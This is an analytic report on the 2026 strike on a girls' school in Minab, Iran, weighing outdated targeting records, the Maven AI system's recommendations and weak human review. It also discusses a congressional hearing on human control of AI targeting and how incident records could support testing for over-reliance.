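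As of 26 November, the Pentagon had released no official findings on the cause, O'Connor reports. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that on 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers the full investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers later cited reports that investigators had submitted their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date.

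Leaks and press investigations point to three possible causes, which could all have contributed.

*Old data* is the best-supported explanation. Several news organisations have reported that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

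The evidence about AI output has changed. In March, officials told reporters that investigators had examined AI and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In October, Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. EconoTimes, summarising that report, stresses that Bloomberg did not say Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

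Human review also appears to have been weak. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Senator Mark Kelly told Cooper at a hearing that he understood the command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one (Senator Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). The Pentagon's inspector general separately found that the department no longer had the staff to meet its legal duties on civilian harm, as Crow and Warren (2026) note in a letter.

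If these reports are right, Maven passed on an old mistake, in which a school was taken for a base, rather than making a new one by misreading an image. People then approved the mistake. That would explain why officials blamed old data in March while others blamed over-confidence in October.

The strike would be strong evidence of over-reliance if reviewers had the time and information to catch the error. Public sources and satellite images showed a school, but reviewers may not have seen them. Semafor points out that people working from the outdated record had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new images. The reviewers might have made the same mistake with a paper list. Maven could still have made the mistake more likely by leaving them less time or by making the old record look freshly checked.

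David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person could still have over-relied on the software.

No published test covers this failure. Testing a recogniser on new images would not reveal an old label in a database. Testers would need to give a targeting cell some out-of-date records, make current images available, and count how many officers check the images.

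### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the witnesses were concerned about more than weapons that select their own targets.

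The hearing appears to be the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university and a governance institute. The record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. The witness list has nobody from the Pentagon, so the military does not seem to have answered the witnesses there.

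In March, Cooper defended the military's use of AI, saying that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. According to Asia Times, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether, and at what point, people review AI's output in the Iran campaign. A useful answer would include how long any reviews take and how many errors they catch.

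One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, disputed the military's position in November, telling O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, so mistakes will follow. His argument is plausible and fits the finding that people check less when they are busy. But neither Feldstein nor Cooper gave measured review times or error rates. Both claims about speed could be true, since faster software can help officers with easy targets and leave them too little time for hard ones.

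### What an incident record can establish

A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that a system can fail in a particular way. The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado showed that a trained crew will not always notice when the system displays a friendly aircraft as a missile.

It cannot show how often crews take that path. The Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements in 2003 hit friendly forces, which matches two aircraft and nine missiles. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. It is not an over-reliance rate either, because the 11 leave out every false missile that a crew recognised and ignored. Counting both shootdowns as accepted errors, these invented totals show how much that matters:

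| False missiles that crews saw | Accepted | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% |

The same problem affects Minab. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes, but its error rate cannot be inferred from one notorious error. Investigators study the deaths that become public, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never attract attention. The number of bad recommendations that officers caught is also unknown.

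It can be just as difficult to establish whether AI contributed to a strike. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about a February 2024 strike that killed a young man, Central Command answered that its investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. Outsiders could not check this without the records. Lists of AI incidents can also overstate AI's role. Mackiewicz attributes a 2021 American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul partly to automated analysis of movements, but the Air Force's inspector general instead blamed mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved.

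Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Logs of what officers looked at would help investigators distinguish errors caused by bad data from those caused by poor checking. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary strikes would help them estimate how often such errors occur.

Incidents are more immediately useful as material for tests. Testers could show crews a friendly aircraft marked with a missile's icon, an airliner that the crews have reason to expect is a fighter, and a school still labelled as a military site, then count how many they identify correctly.
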